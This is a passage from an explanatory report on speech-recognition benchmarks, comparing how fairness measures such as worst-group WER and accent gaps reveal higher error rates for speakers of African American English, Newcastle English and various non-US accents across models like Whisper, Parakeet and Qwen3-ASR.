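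Hugging Face left the private sets out of the default average because the companies that supplied them might also have supplied training data for the ranked systems. It asked both companies not to give the test recordings to clients, but acknowledged that similar recordings from the same company could still help a system. Wei Chu, a researcher who commented on the announcement, raised the same concern, noting that both companies sell data to the developers of those systems. Chu added that many good open datasets go unused because their creators have no sales team. One of the maintainers agreed about the risk, said it was why the default average excluded the private sets, and invited researchers to propose datasets through the project's public code repository.

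Using two vendors reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A system trained on one vendor's data would have an advantage on half of the overall private average, and a system trained on both vendors' data would have an advantage on all of it. *Position*, a paper on AI leaderboards and the Global South, argues more generally that leaderboards lack independent governance and conflict-of-interest policies. It also argues that good regional tests already exist, including LAHAJA in India, but that nothing requires the global leaderboards to use them.

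### The default average in December 2026

Hugging Face has broadened the coverage of its Open ASR Leaderboard. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language* (Bezzam, Banga and colleagues) describes new test sets for Hindi and Indian English with 4,888 speakers, none of whom appear in both the public and private parts. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced two more accents on 6 November. On 2 December, *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) introduced 300 clips of workplace English full of file paths, phone numbers and similar details.

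It is unclear which of these count towards the default average. In May it covered only public sets, presumably the same eight as in March, because Cohere's model averaged 5.42% and NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen 5.63% in both months. Zhong and Bezzam place their clips among the English short-form results, which produce the leaderboard's main ranking, but do not say whether the default average includes them. Comparing a December score with one from March therefore requires checking which sets are switched on.

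### Measures that keep the groups apart

The simplest remedy is to publish a WER for each group. According to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), this is the most common practice in research on fairness in speech technology. A list of twenty rates is hard to rank systems by, however, so researchers also use summary measures that are sensitive to the worst-served group:

worst-group WER = the highest WER of any group

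absolute gap = WER_worst − WER_best

relative gap = (WER_worst − WER_best) / WER_best

Some papers instead report the ratio WER_worst / WER_best, which is the relative gap plus one. The table shows these measures for the two models from the start of this section and for a third that performs poorly for every group.

| | Group A | Group B | Pooled average | Worst-group WER | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
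|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 25% | 7.0% | 25% | 20 points | 400% |
| Model 2 | 3% | 30% | 5.7% | 30% | 27 points | 900% |
| Model 3 | 20% | 25% | 20.5% | 25% | 5 points | 25% |

Model 1 scores better than Model 2 on all three measures. But Models 1 and 3 have the same worst-group WER, and Model 3 scores best on both gap measures, although it is no better than Model 1 for group B and its WER for group A is four times as high.

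*How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) compared such measures on Dutch speech and found a similar effect. The systems made more errors when people were talking to a machine than when they were reading aloud, yet the measured bias was lower, because errors also rose for the group used as the yardstick. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on selected recordings, often reduced the error rate but increased the measured bias, partly because results for the yardstick group improved.

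The absolute and relative gaps can also move in opposite directions. If a new model cuts the WER from 10% to 2% for one group and from 20% to 5% for another, the absolute gap shrinks from 10 points to 3, but the relative gap grows from 100% to 150%. The absolute gap better shows how many extra corrections the second group has to make, while the relative gap better shows whether the two groups' error rates fell in proportion. The relative gap also depends on which rate is the base. Model 1's WER is 400% higher for group B than for group A, or equivalently 80% lower for group A than for group B.

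The pruning study reports both kinds of measure for this reason. As pruning removed more of Whisper, the WER gap between Black and Asian speakers, the worst- and best-served groups, grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points. Most of that increase is what general deterioration would produce. Overall WER rose from 21.6% to 37.6%, and if every group's errors had grown by the same factor, the gap would have reached about 23.5 points. Black speakers still had the largest absolute increase in errors, since they started with the highest error rate.

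Worst-group WER depends on how finely the tester divides speakers into groups. Splitting a group in two can raise the highest rate but never lower it, and a tiny group can come out worst by chance. The pruning study therefore analysed only groups with at least 200 recordings and 30 minutes of audio. This guards against chance results, but it also excludes the smallest groups, which a system may well serve worst.

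A further option is to calculate a WER for each speaker and average over the speakers:

mean speaker WER = (WER_1 + WER_2 + … + WER_n) / n

Averaging the error rates of individual speakers prevents a few talkative people from dominating the result. But it also gives the same weight to someone who said very little, whose rate can be extreme. One speaker at 300% would add as much to the mean as thirty speakers at 10%. And if group B made up a tenth of the speakers, with everyone at their group's rate, the mean would still be 5.7% for Model 2 and 7.0% for Model 1.

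Aksënova, Chen and colleagues describe another approach: calculating a WER for each recording and reporting the median and the 90th percentile, the value that only the worst tenth of recordings exceed. In the Dutch comparison, the median was usually lower than the mean, even within a single group of speakers, and every system transcribed some recordings perfectly and others very badly. A high 90th percentile shows that some recordings were transcribed badly, which an average can hide, and calculating it requires no information about the speakers. But a group that supplies only 5% of the recordings can lie entirely above the 90th percentile, and identifying the badly served speakers still requires recordings labelled by accent or dialect.

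## Error rates by accent and dialect in English

An average error rate hides more when the groups it covers are further apart. For English, the study that shaped later research is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). It ran interviews with Black and white Americans through commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

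### Black and white speakers in 2020

The speech was spontaneous and came from interviews that linguists had recorded. The 73 Black speakers came from the CORAAL collection and lived in Washington DC, in Rochester, New York, or in Princeville, a rural and almost entirely African American town in North Carolina. They spoke African American English to varying degrees. The 42 white speakers lived in Sacramento or Humboldt County, California. Koenecke and colleagues cut the interviews into clips of 5 to 50 seconds and matched the two groups by age, gender and length of clip. This left 2,141 clips for each group, nearly 20 hours in all.

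Every system had a higher WER for the Black speakers than for the white speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had a WER of 27% for the Black speakers and 15% for the white speakers, while Apple's had 45% and 23%. If Black speakers had supplied a tenth of the words in a test, Microsoft's pooled average would have been 16.2%, only 1.2 points above its rate for white speakers alone.

The group averages also hide variation within each group. Among Black speakers' clips, 23% had a WER above 50%, the point at which Koenecke and colleagues consider a transcript useless, compared with 1.6% of white speakers' clips. Average WER was 41% for Black men, 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

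To find the cause, the researchers considered the two parts that recognisers of the time combined. An acoustic model scores how well a string of words fits the sound, and a language model scores how likely those words are in the first place. The system writes the words with the highest product:

P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The companies did not publish their language models, so Koenecke and colleagues reconstructed each system's vocabulary from its output. Google's, for example, covered at least 98.7% of the Black speakers' words and 98.6% of the white speakers'. In place of the companies' models, they used three public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2, to measure the interviews' perplexity, which is higher when the next word is harder to predict. African American grammar raised perplexity. For example, "he a pastor" scored 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor". Over whole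 clips, however, perplexity was lower for the Black speakers (45, against 55 for the white speakers), at least partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words.

Koenecke and colleagues also compared 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said word for word. Averaged over the five systems, the WER on these phrases was about 19% for the Black speakers and 10% for the white speakers. Different wording cannot explain a gap between identical phrases, so they blamed the acoustic models, and suggested that the companies had trained them on too little speech by Black people. They described the gap as "equally large" on these phrases. This is true of the ratio between the groups, which was about two to one in both comparisons, but the gap in percentage points shrank from 16 to 10.

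All the white speakers were Californian and all the Black speakers lived in the east, so some of the gap could be regional even after matching. The Princeville interviews were also recorded on cassette in 2004. The best evidence that dialect matters comes from Rochester, where the median WER for Black speakers was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. The median for Black speakers was 31% in Washington and 38% in Princeville.

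A linguist counted features of African American English in 150 clips, such as the grammar of "it done changed name" or a dropped final consonant. There were about 5 per hundred words in Rochester, 9 in Washington and 19 in Princeville, and the error rates rose in the same order. With only 13 speakers from Rochester this is hardly conclusive, but it suggests that the systems' errors depend on how a person talks, and that race is a rough stand-in for that.

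### Fourteen accents in call-centre conversations

In April 2026, Beck, Beranek and colleagues published a much broader comparison, *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*. They recorded 156 people with 14 accents playing callers and agents in unscripted conversations about subjects such as banking, travel and insurance. Each accent has 10 to 16 speakers and 8 to 11 hours of speech. Annotators transcribed everything by hand without starting from a machine draft, which could have favoured one system. None of the material had been public before, so developers are unlikely to have trained on it.

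The company tested 12 open models using the Open ASR Leaderboard's scoring rules with some additions. The table gives the WER for each accent in percent.

| Accent | Average of 12 models | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Parakeet v3 | Canary-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| General US | 7.1 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Southern US | 8.8 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| Irish | 9.4 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
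| Canadian | 9.9 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| African American | 10.1 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| British | 11.7 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| South African | 11.9 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 11.4 |
| Welsh | 12.1 | 9.5 | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Mexican | 12.2 | 9.3 | 10.9 | 12.2 |
| Indian | 13.9 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Scottish | 14.1 | 11.1 | 12.1 | 14.3 |
| Chinese | 14.6 | 10.3 | 12.9 | 14.7 |
| Singaporean | 14.8 | 10.9 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
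| All accents | 11.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 11.2 |

The models made roughly twice as many errors on the accents they recognized worst as on General US English. For five of the 12 models, error rates on the best- and worst-recognized accents differed by more than ten percentage points.

NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen had an average word error rate of 5.63% on the leaderboard in March 2026. On the call-centre recordings, its rate was 5.2% for Australians and 5.8% for General US speakers, but 12.1% for Singaporeans and 12.3% for Scots. The leaderboard uses different recordings, so the close match for Americans is partly luck. Even so, anyone relying on the leaderboard average would have expected fewer than half the errors the model made for Scottish and Singaporean speakers.

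The models' ranking changed less than their scores did. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had the lowest average WER and the lowest WER for 13 of the 14 accents. The exception was Indian English, for which Microsoft's Phi-4 did best, at 9.4%.

Beck and colleagues argue that a better average WER does not bring a smaller relative gap between accents. They report a relative gap of 26% and an average of 11.2% for Canary-1B, compared with 48% and 9.2% for Parakeet v3. Both gap figures seem to be missing their first digit. In the paper's own results, Canary-1B's WER ranges from 6.6% to 14.9%, a gap of 126% relative to the lower rate, and Parakeet's ranges from 5.2% to 12.9%, a gap of 148%.

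With the digits restored, the comparison still goes the way they describe, but it is not typical of the 12 models. The five with average error rates below 10% have relative gaps of 125% to 148%. Of the other seven, all but Canary-1B have gaps of 148% to 255%. The pattern is clearer in percentage points, where the gap is 6.4 points for the most accurate model and 23.7 for the least accurate. On this test, models with lower average error rates usually had lower error rates on their worst accents too, though their accuracy still differed greatly between accents.

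Some of the differences between accents probably have little to do with accent. Canadian speakers had a WER of 9.9%, nearly three points above General US speakers, although the two accents are very similar. With about ten people per group, a few fast or indistinct talkers can move a group's rate by that much. The way a recording is cut up also matters, because most of these models work on short pieces of audio. Whisper Large v3 averaged 10.7% on audio cut by hand and 15.0% on the automatically cut audio used for the accent results. A gap of two or three points in this table is therefore weak evidence of an accent effect, but a gap of seven points that recurs in all 12 models is hard to attribute to chance differences in cutting or the peculiarities of one model.

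### Accents from Africa and Nepal

The only African accent in the call-centre recordings is South African, and earlier evidence suggested that models would do badly on others. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*, a 2023 collection of nearly 40 hours of video calls between friends, reports that the best model tested had an average WER of 19.7%, against 2.7% on clean American read speech. Accent accounts for only part of that difference, because the calls were casual conversations. All the models did worse on Jamaican, Indonesian, Nigerian and Kenyan speakers.

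*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (November 2025) makes it easier to separate the two, because it covers several kinds of African-accented speech and gives the same models' results on the standard sets. The table shows WERs in percent for two widely used open models and a system from Intron, which built the benchmark and trained its own system on African speech.

| Recordings | Parakeet v2 | Whisper Large v3 | Intron-Sahara V2 |
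|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech audiobooks | 1.7 | 2.0 | – |
| AMI meetings | 11.2 | 16.0 | – |
| European Parliament | 6.0 | 9.5 | – |
| African accents, read medical and general text | 30.2 | 26.5 | 11.8 |
| African accents, conversations | 11.2 | 13.5 | 12.0 |
| African parliaments | 18.5 | 20.0 | 13.0 |
| African accents, read prompts with names and numbers | 41.9 | 43.2 | 11.7 |

The models made 13 to 18 times as many errors on read speech in African accents as on LibriSpeech, which is also read speech. But on African conversations, Parakeet did as well as it does on the AMI meetings, and Whisper did slightly better. Read speech is normally easier to recognise than conversation, so something other than accent must make the read recordings hard. The most likely explanation is vocabulary, since the recordings include clinical terms and the worst results are on prompts full of African names.

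The parliamentary comparison falls in between, with two to three times as many errors on African speeches as on European ones, though the African recordings are noisier. The paper's text gives error rates of 30% to 45% for the two open models on general African speech, which is higher than its own results show.

Several other models had error rates near 100% on the African conversations, including Canary-Qwen at 96.6%. Accent is not a plausible reason, given Canary-Qwen's results on AppTek's 14 accents. The conversations are long recordings, and many of these models need short ones. Including such failures in an average for "African accents" would greatly overstate the errors caused by accent.

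Intron's system had the lowest WER on most of the African sets, which fits the idea that the problem lies in the training data. But Intron has an interest in the result and collected most of the test recordings itself, so its system may be suited to those recordings in ways that would not carry over to other African speech.

Other work has found that Nigerian English is not always especially difficult to recognise. Weilinghoff (2025) used Whisper to transcribe established linguistic corpora of Nigerian and Scottish English and concluded that it could handle both, with slightly lower accuracy for the Nigerian speakers. Larger versions of Whisper made fewer errors.

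The African results diverge so widely that scores on the leaderboard's new Egyptian and Nigerian sets, which Bezzam announced with the company Liva AI, will depend heavily on what the speakers are saying. The same model could plausibly have a word error rate of 11% on Nigerians chatting and 40% on Nigerians reading out names.

The most extreme recent figures come from Nepal. Dahal and Dahal (2026), in *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition*, asked 57 people to record themselves through a website. The 22 prompts were 11 sentences that together cover the sounds of English, 10 prompts on subjects such as history or health, and one request to talk freely. The best two models, large versions of Whisper and of NVIDIA's Conformer, had a WER of about 38% on these recordings, against 3.0% and 2.2% on LibriSpeech. Smaller versions had WERs of 55% and 46% on the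 recordings.

These models almost certainly do badly on Nepali speakers, but 38% is probably not a fair estimate of the effect of accent. The LibriSpeech figures come from the developers' own descriptions of the models, so the two sets of results were not scored the same way. The paper does not give its text normalisation rules, and Kuhn and colleagues found that leaving out normalisation can double a WER. The models are also several years old.

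Poor recordings are unlikely to explain the errors, since Dahal and Dahal judged 93% of the sessions clean or only mildly noisy. Google's Gemini, rather than a person, wrote the reference transcripts for the free-speech answers, but those answers can't have made much difference because they are only one prompt in 22. Most participants were young, had degrees and worked in engineering or technology. People with less schooling in English might well have got worse results.

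### African American English in newer systems

African American English is the most studied dialect in this literature, and two 2026 tests show how current models handle it. In AppTek's conversations, all 12 models made more errors for African American speakers than for General US speakers, with increases of 30% to 55%. The average WER was 10.1% for African American speakers and 7.1% for General US speakers. However, nine of the ten African American speakers were women. Koenecke and colleagues found much higher error rates for Black men than for Black women, so a balanced group might have shown a larger gap.

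Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine open models on Fair-Speech, in which Americans of different ethnic groups read the same prompts. All nine had their highest WER on Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's WER was 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. Whisper Large v3's was 10.3% and 9.4%, a difference small enough to be chance.

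Whisper's small racial gap does little for Black speakers, who would still get fewer errors from Qwen. Because read prompts leave out the dialect's grammar, the result also doesn't show that Whisper can handle it. It does show that a model can avoid a racial gap like the one reported in 2020 without being designed to.

### How an accent or dialect becomes an error

Speech recognisers learn which sounds go with which words from recordings paired with transcripts. An accent or dialect that is rare in those recordings has little influence on what they learn. A recogniser matches such speech to the nearest pattern it has learned, which may belong to another word.

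Serditova and Tang (2026), in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, studied recognition errors in the English of Newcastle, in north-east England. They used interviews with 83 local people and tested Rev AI, a commercial system, set to British English. It had been the most accurate of four systems in their earlier tests, but its WER on this kind of speech was still about 32%. Two phoneticians listened to the recordings and classified 3,005 errors that they could connect to a feature of the dialect. They excluded errors from noise or overlapping speech and errors with no clear cause, so the proportions below describe only errors linked to the dialect.

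Pronunciation accounted for 61% of these errors. Many Newcastle speakers pronounce the vowel in "say" close to the standard vowel in "see", and the system wrote "see" for "say", or "seeing" for "saying", 36 times. "Fail" became "feel" for the same reason. "Like" became "lake", "work" became "wake" and "son" became "soon". Newcastle speakers also tend to weaken the consonants p, t and k in the middle of words, and the system wrote "bump" for "bottom" and "a market" for "supermarket".

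To check the link, Serditova and Tang measured the vowels of 12 speakers. The woman with one error of this type had vowels close to the standard ones, while a man with 15 such errors and a woman with 12 had the traditional local vowels. These are selected examples, and two women with quite similar vowels had one error and five, but the measurements suggest that the errors are linked to pronunciation itself and not just to where the speaker lives.

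Local vocabulary accounted for another 20%. "Aye", the local word for "yes", caused the most trouble, and place names such as Sunderland and Gateshead also caused errors. African names presumably cause errors for the same reason, since a system tends to replace rare or unseen words with more familiar ones that sound similar.

Grammar works differently, because the system may recognise the sounds correctly and still write something else. Suppose a speaker from Newcastle says "me life" for "my life". The sound might fit "me life" five times as well as "my life", but if the language model rates "my life" as 100 times more likely, the combined score favours "my life" by 20 to 1. Such changes, which Serditova and Tang call standardisation, made up 10% of the errors. "Four year" became "four years", and "I've never really spoke" became "I've never really spoken". In these examples the meaning is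 unchanged, but a linguist or a court might need the exact words.

In a further 8%, the dialect's grammar led to output that distorted the meaning. "I says" became "I said", "divn't" (don't) became "didn't", and "me own" became "New Orleans". Serditova and Tang also cite a 2020 study by Martin and Tang, which found more errors both on the African American habitual "be" (as in "he be working" for something he does regularly) and on the words around it.

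Because these features vary with social position, the errors do too. Men's speech accounted for 57% of the errors in the Newcastle study, and working-class speakers had a larger share of grammatical errors than middle-class speakers (12% against 7%). Serditova and Tang attribute the difference between men and women to men's greater use of non-standard forms, which sociolinguists have documented for decades. The same explanation would fit the high error rates of Black men in the 2020 study, who also used more dialect features than the women. The statistical evidence from Newcastle is weak, though. Once the researchers allowed for differences between individuals, only the gap between men and women in vocabulary errors was clearly larger than chance would explain, and neither age nor class was a reliable predictor.

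The Newcastle results and the 2020 study both indicate that pronunciation matters most. They differ somewhat on the language model, which Koenecke and colleagues found did not cause the overall gap. Both can be right, because dialect grammar such as "he a pastor" can cause individual errors without being common enough to raise the average much. In the 150 American clips that the linguist annotated, pronunciation features outnumbered grammatical features by seven to one.

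### Whether a stronger language model helps everyone

A language model can correct speech recognition errors as well as cause them. If someone from Newcastle says "I'll say goodbye" and the vowel sounds like "see", a language model will probably still choose "say", because "I'll see goodbye" is unlikely. In "did you say it?" both words fit, so the choice depends on the vowel. It is therefore unclear whether giving the language model more influence helps or harms people with less common accents.

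This has become a practical question because many new systems pass the sound to a large language model trained mostly on standard English text. Ginjala and colleagues compared three types of system. Wav2Vec2 turns sound into letters without a language model. Three sizes of Whisper learned what wording is likely from their training transcripts. The other five models, from the Qwen, Canary and Granite families, contain a large language model.

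Black speakers had the highest error rate even in Wav2Vec2, at 41.6%, which supports the view that the gap begins with the sound. Ginjala and colleagues compared the other types of model by dividing the highest WER of any ethnic group by the lowest. This ratio was 3.1 to 4.0 for the Whisper models, 3.0 and 3.7 for the two Qwen models, and 2.3 and 2.5 for the two Granite models. They conclude that large language models do not widen racial gaps.

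The evidence for that is limited in two ways. The ratio compares the highest and lowest error rates among seven ethnic groups, and comparing Black and white speakers directly can give a different result. On that comparison, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B has a ratio of 3.0 and Whisper Large v3 only 1.1. More importantly, the speakers all read the same prompts, which contained no dialect grammar for a language model to "correct". The test therefore shows how these models handle accents, but not how they handle dialect grammar such as "he a pastor" in conversation.

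On sentences that volunteers read for Common Voice, every model had its highest error rates for Indian and African accents. Error rates varied least across accents for Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, from 4.4% to 8.0%.

As in the pruning study, the average improved while one group's results got worse. From the medium version of Whisper to Large v3, overall WER on Common Voice fell from 12.6% to 11.0%, but WER for Indian speakers rose from 13.2% to 19.0%. Large v3 recognised the Indian speakers' words better, with fewer substitutions, but it inserted more words that nobody had said. These insertions caused the rise in WER, going from 1.5% to 9.6% of the reference words. For American speakers, Large v3 inserted less than 1%.

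Some of the added words were plausible inventions, such as "go and see what happens" where the speaker had said "grow sea monkeys". Others came from loops in which the model kept repeating a phrase, and these made up 43% of the insertions. The Indian sample has only 511 clips and about 5,000 words, so a small number of loops could account for much of the increase. The problem also varies between model versions. In AppTek's conversations, Whisper Large v3 had a WER of 11.9% for Indian speakers, one of its better results, while the previous version, Large v2, had 33.0%, far above its rate for any other accent.

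Ginjala and colleagues suspect that how a model processes audio matters more than the size of its language model. Of three models with around two billion parameters, the one that compressed the audio least before passing it on had the smallest accent ratio (1.8), and the one that compressed it most had the largest (3.3). This evidence is tentative because the models also differ in their training data, and the order of those two models reversed when the researchers compared ethnic groups.

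Their last experiment tested how well the results on clean recordings hold up when the audio is degraded. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had the most even results across speaker groups on clean speech, but its results were much less even in moderate noise, where people often use their phones. With background noise ten decibels quieter than the speech, its WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian speakers and fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadians. Inserting silence into the recordings had a larger effect on the smallest Whisper model, whose error rate roughly quadrupled for African speakers and hardly changed for Canadians. Severe damage to the audio narrowed the relative gaps because the models then did badly for everyone.

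## Whether newer models have closed the accent gap

A newer, larger version of Whisper was worse at transcribing Indian speakers than an earlier one. Developers usually expect bigger models trained on more speech to make fewer errors for everyone, so that accent gaps fade without special effort. Metzger and colleagues tested this expectation on the 16 models whose benchmarks they had counted, which range from Mozilla's DeepSpeech (October 2021) to Meta's Omnilingual (November 2025).

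### Sixteen models on the same recordings

The researchers wanted recordings that the developers had not used in their own evaluations, with accent labels and with speakers of a standard accent for comparison. Of 39 candidate collections, they kept four, which they divided into eight test sets:

- The Speech Accent Archive, in which people with 12 accents read the same short paragraph.
- L2-Arctic, in which 24 second-language speakers, four for each of six first languages, read sentences. In a separate set, 22 of them describe a series of pictures.
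- OpenSLR83, in which volunteers from six regions of Britain and Ireland read sentences.
- ALLSTAR, in which university students with about 20 accents read from *The Little Prince*, the Declaration of Human Rights and two lists of short sentences from a hearing test. Each text is a separate test set.

For each set, Metzger and colleagues found the accent with the highest average WER across all 16 models. The gap is that accent's WER minus the WER of the standard accent, which is Southern British English for OpenSLR83 and Mainstream US English for the rest. They use the same accent for every model, even if another accent has a higher WER on some of them.

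The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish compared with Southern British English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented compared with Mainstream US English in the *Little Prince* readings. Some of the latest models still had gaps of about 10 points on read sentences and 20 on unscripted speech, while error rates for Mainstream US English were often close to zero.

### Measuring a trend

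An invented example with five models, oldest first, shows how the researchers looked for a trend.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent A | 20% | 12% | 18% | 10% | 14% |
| Standard accent | 5% | 4% | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| Gap (points) | 15 | 8 | 13 | 7 | 10 |

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) compares the order of the release dates with the order of the gaps. It is −1 if the gap shrinks with every release and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. With n models, and d for the difference between a model's places in the two orders,

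ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Ranked from smallest to largest, the five gaps are 5th, 2nd, 4th, 1st and 3rd. The squared differences between these ranks and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 add up to 30, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 180/120, or −0.5. The gap tends to shrink, but unevenly.

On the real data, the decline in the gap was statistically significant in only two of the eight sets, L2-Arctic's read sentences (ρ = −0.60) and OpenSLR83 (ρ = −0.75). One of Alibaba's Qwen-Audio models did best on L2-Arctic's Vietnamese speakers but still had a gap of 10 points. In OpenSLR83, the gap for Irish accents widened with each of the most recent releases, and Omnilingual's was back at the whole-period average of 9.2 points.

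For the other six sets, the test could easily have missed a moderate decline in the gap, because with 16 models a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.5 to be significant. The result means that nobody can count on the gap shrinking with each release, but it doesn't show that the gap has stayed the same.

### Mean degradation

Metzger and colleagues also asked which accents suffer more when a later model is worse than an earlier one. They compare every model with every earlier model and keep only the pairs in which the WER rose:

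mean degradation = average of (later WER − earlier WER), over pairs where the later WER is higher.

In the invented example, accent A has three such pairs. Its WER rose by 6 points from Model 2 to Model 3, by 2 from Model 2 to Model 5, and by 4 from Model 4 to Model 5, so its mean degradation is (6 + 2 + 4) / 3, or 4 points. The standard accent has two rises of 1 point each, so its mean degradation is 1 point. But accent A's WER fell from 20% to 14% over the whole period, and the gap narrowed by a third. Mean degradation doesn't reflect improvements or how often the setbacks happened.

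The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Test set | Accent with the highest average WER | Its mean degradation | Standard accent's mean degradation | Difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 | Yes |
| L2-Arctic, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 | No |
| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 | No |
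| ALLSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 | Yes |
| ALLSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 | Yes |
| ALLSTAR, hearing test, list 1 | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 | Yes |
| ALLSTAR, hearing test, list 2 | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 | Yes |

The last column reports a bootstrap test. The researchers resampled the WERs for both accents 1,000 times, each time recalculating the mean degradation for each accent and checking whether it was still higher for the non-standard one. The near-tie in the Speech Accent Archive comes from the first version of Whisper, which did badly on American readers.

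The largest increase in WER from an older model to a newer one was for Nkore speakers on the second hearing-test list, where Meta's MMS (May 2023) had a WER 65 points higher than Whisper Large v2, released five months earlier. On the first list, the difference was 45 points. Both models did much better on Mainstream US English, and the difference between them was far smaller there.

### How much the setbacks prove

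The six significant results out of eight are weaker confirmation than they seem, because all six come from L2-Arctic and ALLSTAR, where most speakers were students at two American universities. ALLSTAR has 102 second-language speakers with 21 first languages, or about five for each, so a result for "Nkore English" may describe very few people. The unscripted part of L2-Arctic has only 22 recordings, and they are compared with a single recording of American speech that one of the researchers made, so the bootstrap test cannot separate an accent effect from the peculiarities of that one voice.

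The hearing-test sentences last 1.7 seconds on average. Canary transcribed one of them, "the salt shaker is empty", as "the sword sheikah is empty". Two wrong words out of five make a WER of 40%, so error rates on sentences this short can vary widely.

The choice of accent also biases the comparison. Metzger and colleagues picked the accent with the highest average error after seeing the results, and a large increase in error from one model to the next raises an accent's average. The 65-point jump alone adds about four points to the average for Nkore speakers over 16 models. Accents with large swings were therefore more likely to be chosen, and the bootstrap test does not correct for this.

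The same percentage increase in errors adds more points to a higher error rate. If a new model made 50% more errors for everyone, one accent's WER might rise from 4% to 6% and another's from 20% to 30%. This effect probably explains some of the difference in mean degradation, but not the whole pattern. On *The Little Prince*, Vietnamese speakers' WER was on average 26 points above the Americans', but their mean degradation was only 1.4 times as high, so their results were steadier relative to their error rates. On the hearing-test lists, the Nkore speakers' mean degradation was about five times as high as the Americans'.

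The accent rankings do not depend on which accent the researchers picked. In each of the seven sets that include Mainstream US English, at most two accents had lower mean degradation, out of as many as 22 in a set. This supports the claim that American speech is unusually well protected, though American speakers also start from low error rates. In the British set, by contrast, speakers from Wales, Scotland, the Midlands and northern England all had less degradation than speakers of the southern standard.

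Metzger and colleagues concluded in an earlier draft that substantial setbacks were more likely for minority accents. The current version reports only that the selected accents had a higher mean degradation. The measure cannot establish more than that, because it records how large setbacks are, not how often they occur.

### Whether a later model is a successor

Ordering 16 models by release date treats each as a successor to the earlier ones, but they were built for different purposes. MMS covers over 1,000 languages and Omnilingual over 1,600, and most of the largest falls that Metzger and colleagues single out involve one of these two. MMS transcribed "Please call Stella. Ask her" as "please costella escr", as expected from a system that spells out sounds with little help from a language model. Someone who needed English transcription in 2023 had no reason to replace Whisper with MMS.

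Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that the models come from different teams with different goals, but they aim to describe the field as a whole, so their argument doesn't require each model to replace the last. In these tests, any accuracy lost to greater breadth was lost mostly on English speakers with less common accents, not evenly across all English speakers. That fits their explanation that developers check for losses on American speech but rarely on other speech. The study doesn't test this explanation against others, such as the amount of accented English in each model's training data.

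For someone choosing a system today, the best available model matters more than the average release. *Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, which tested systems on the Speech Accent Archive, L2-Arctic and a set of Indian recordings, reports that Whisper and the commercial services Deepgram and AssemblyAI did significantly better than DeepSpeech, though DeepSpeech is a weak baseline. Systems have clearly become better at transcribing accented speech since 2021, but they have also improved for speakers with standard accents, so the gap may not have closed.

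### Newer and larger versions of the same model

Comparing models from one developer avoids much of the problem of different aims. AppTek's call-centre recordings allow four such comparisons, two between successive versions and two between model sizes. The table uses the error rates Beck and colleagues report for 14 accents. The gap is the error rate for the worst accent minus the rate for General US English.

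| Model | Average WER | General US | Worst accent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large v2 | 16.0% | 11.0% | 33.0% (Indian) | 22.0 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 15.0% | 9.9% | 20.1% (Chinese) | 10.2 |
| Parakeet v2 | 9.6% | 6.2% | 12.6% (Chinese) | 6.4 |
| Parakeet v3 | 9.2% | 5.5% | 12.9% (Chinese) | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 9.2% | 5.6% | 12.4% (Singaporean) | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.3% | 5.0% | 11.1% (Scottish) | 6.1 |
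| Granite 2B | 13.3% | 7.9% | 19.1% (Singaporean) | 11.2 |
| Granite 8B | 11.9% | 7.5% | 18.8% (Singaporean) | 11.3 |

Whisper's accent gap halved, but only because WER for Indian speakers fell by 21 points. WER rose for seven of the other 13 accents, including Mexican (14.3% to 18.4%) and South African (16.2% to 19.1%), and the average over those 13 rose from 14.7% to 15.3%. General US English improved by about a point. Some of this may reflect how each version handles automatically segmented audio, because on audio segmented by hand the average over all accents fell much further, from 18.5% to 10.7%.

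With the new version of Parakeet, WER rose by 0.3 points for Chinese speakers and fell or stayed level for the other accents. The accent gap widened by a point because WER fell most for North American and Irish speakers. Developers and most speakers could still reasonably call the new version progress.

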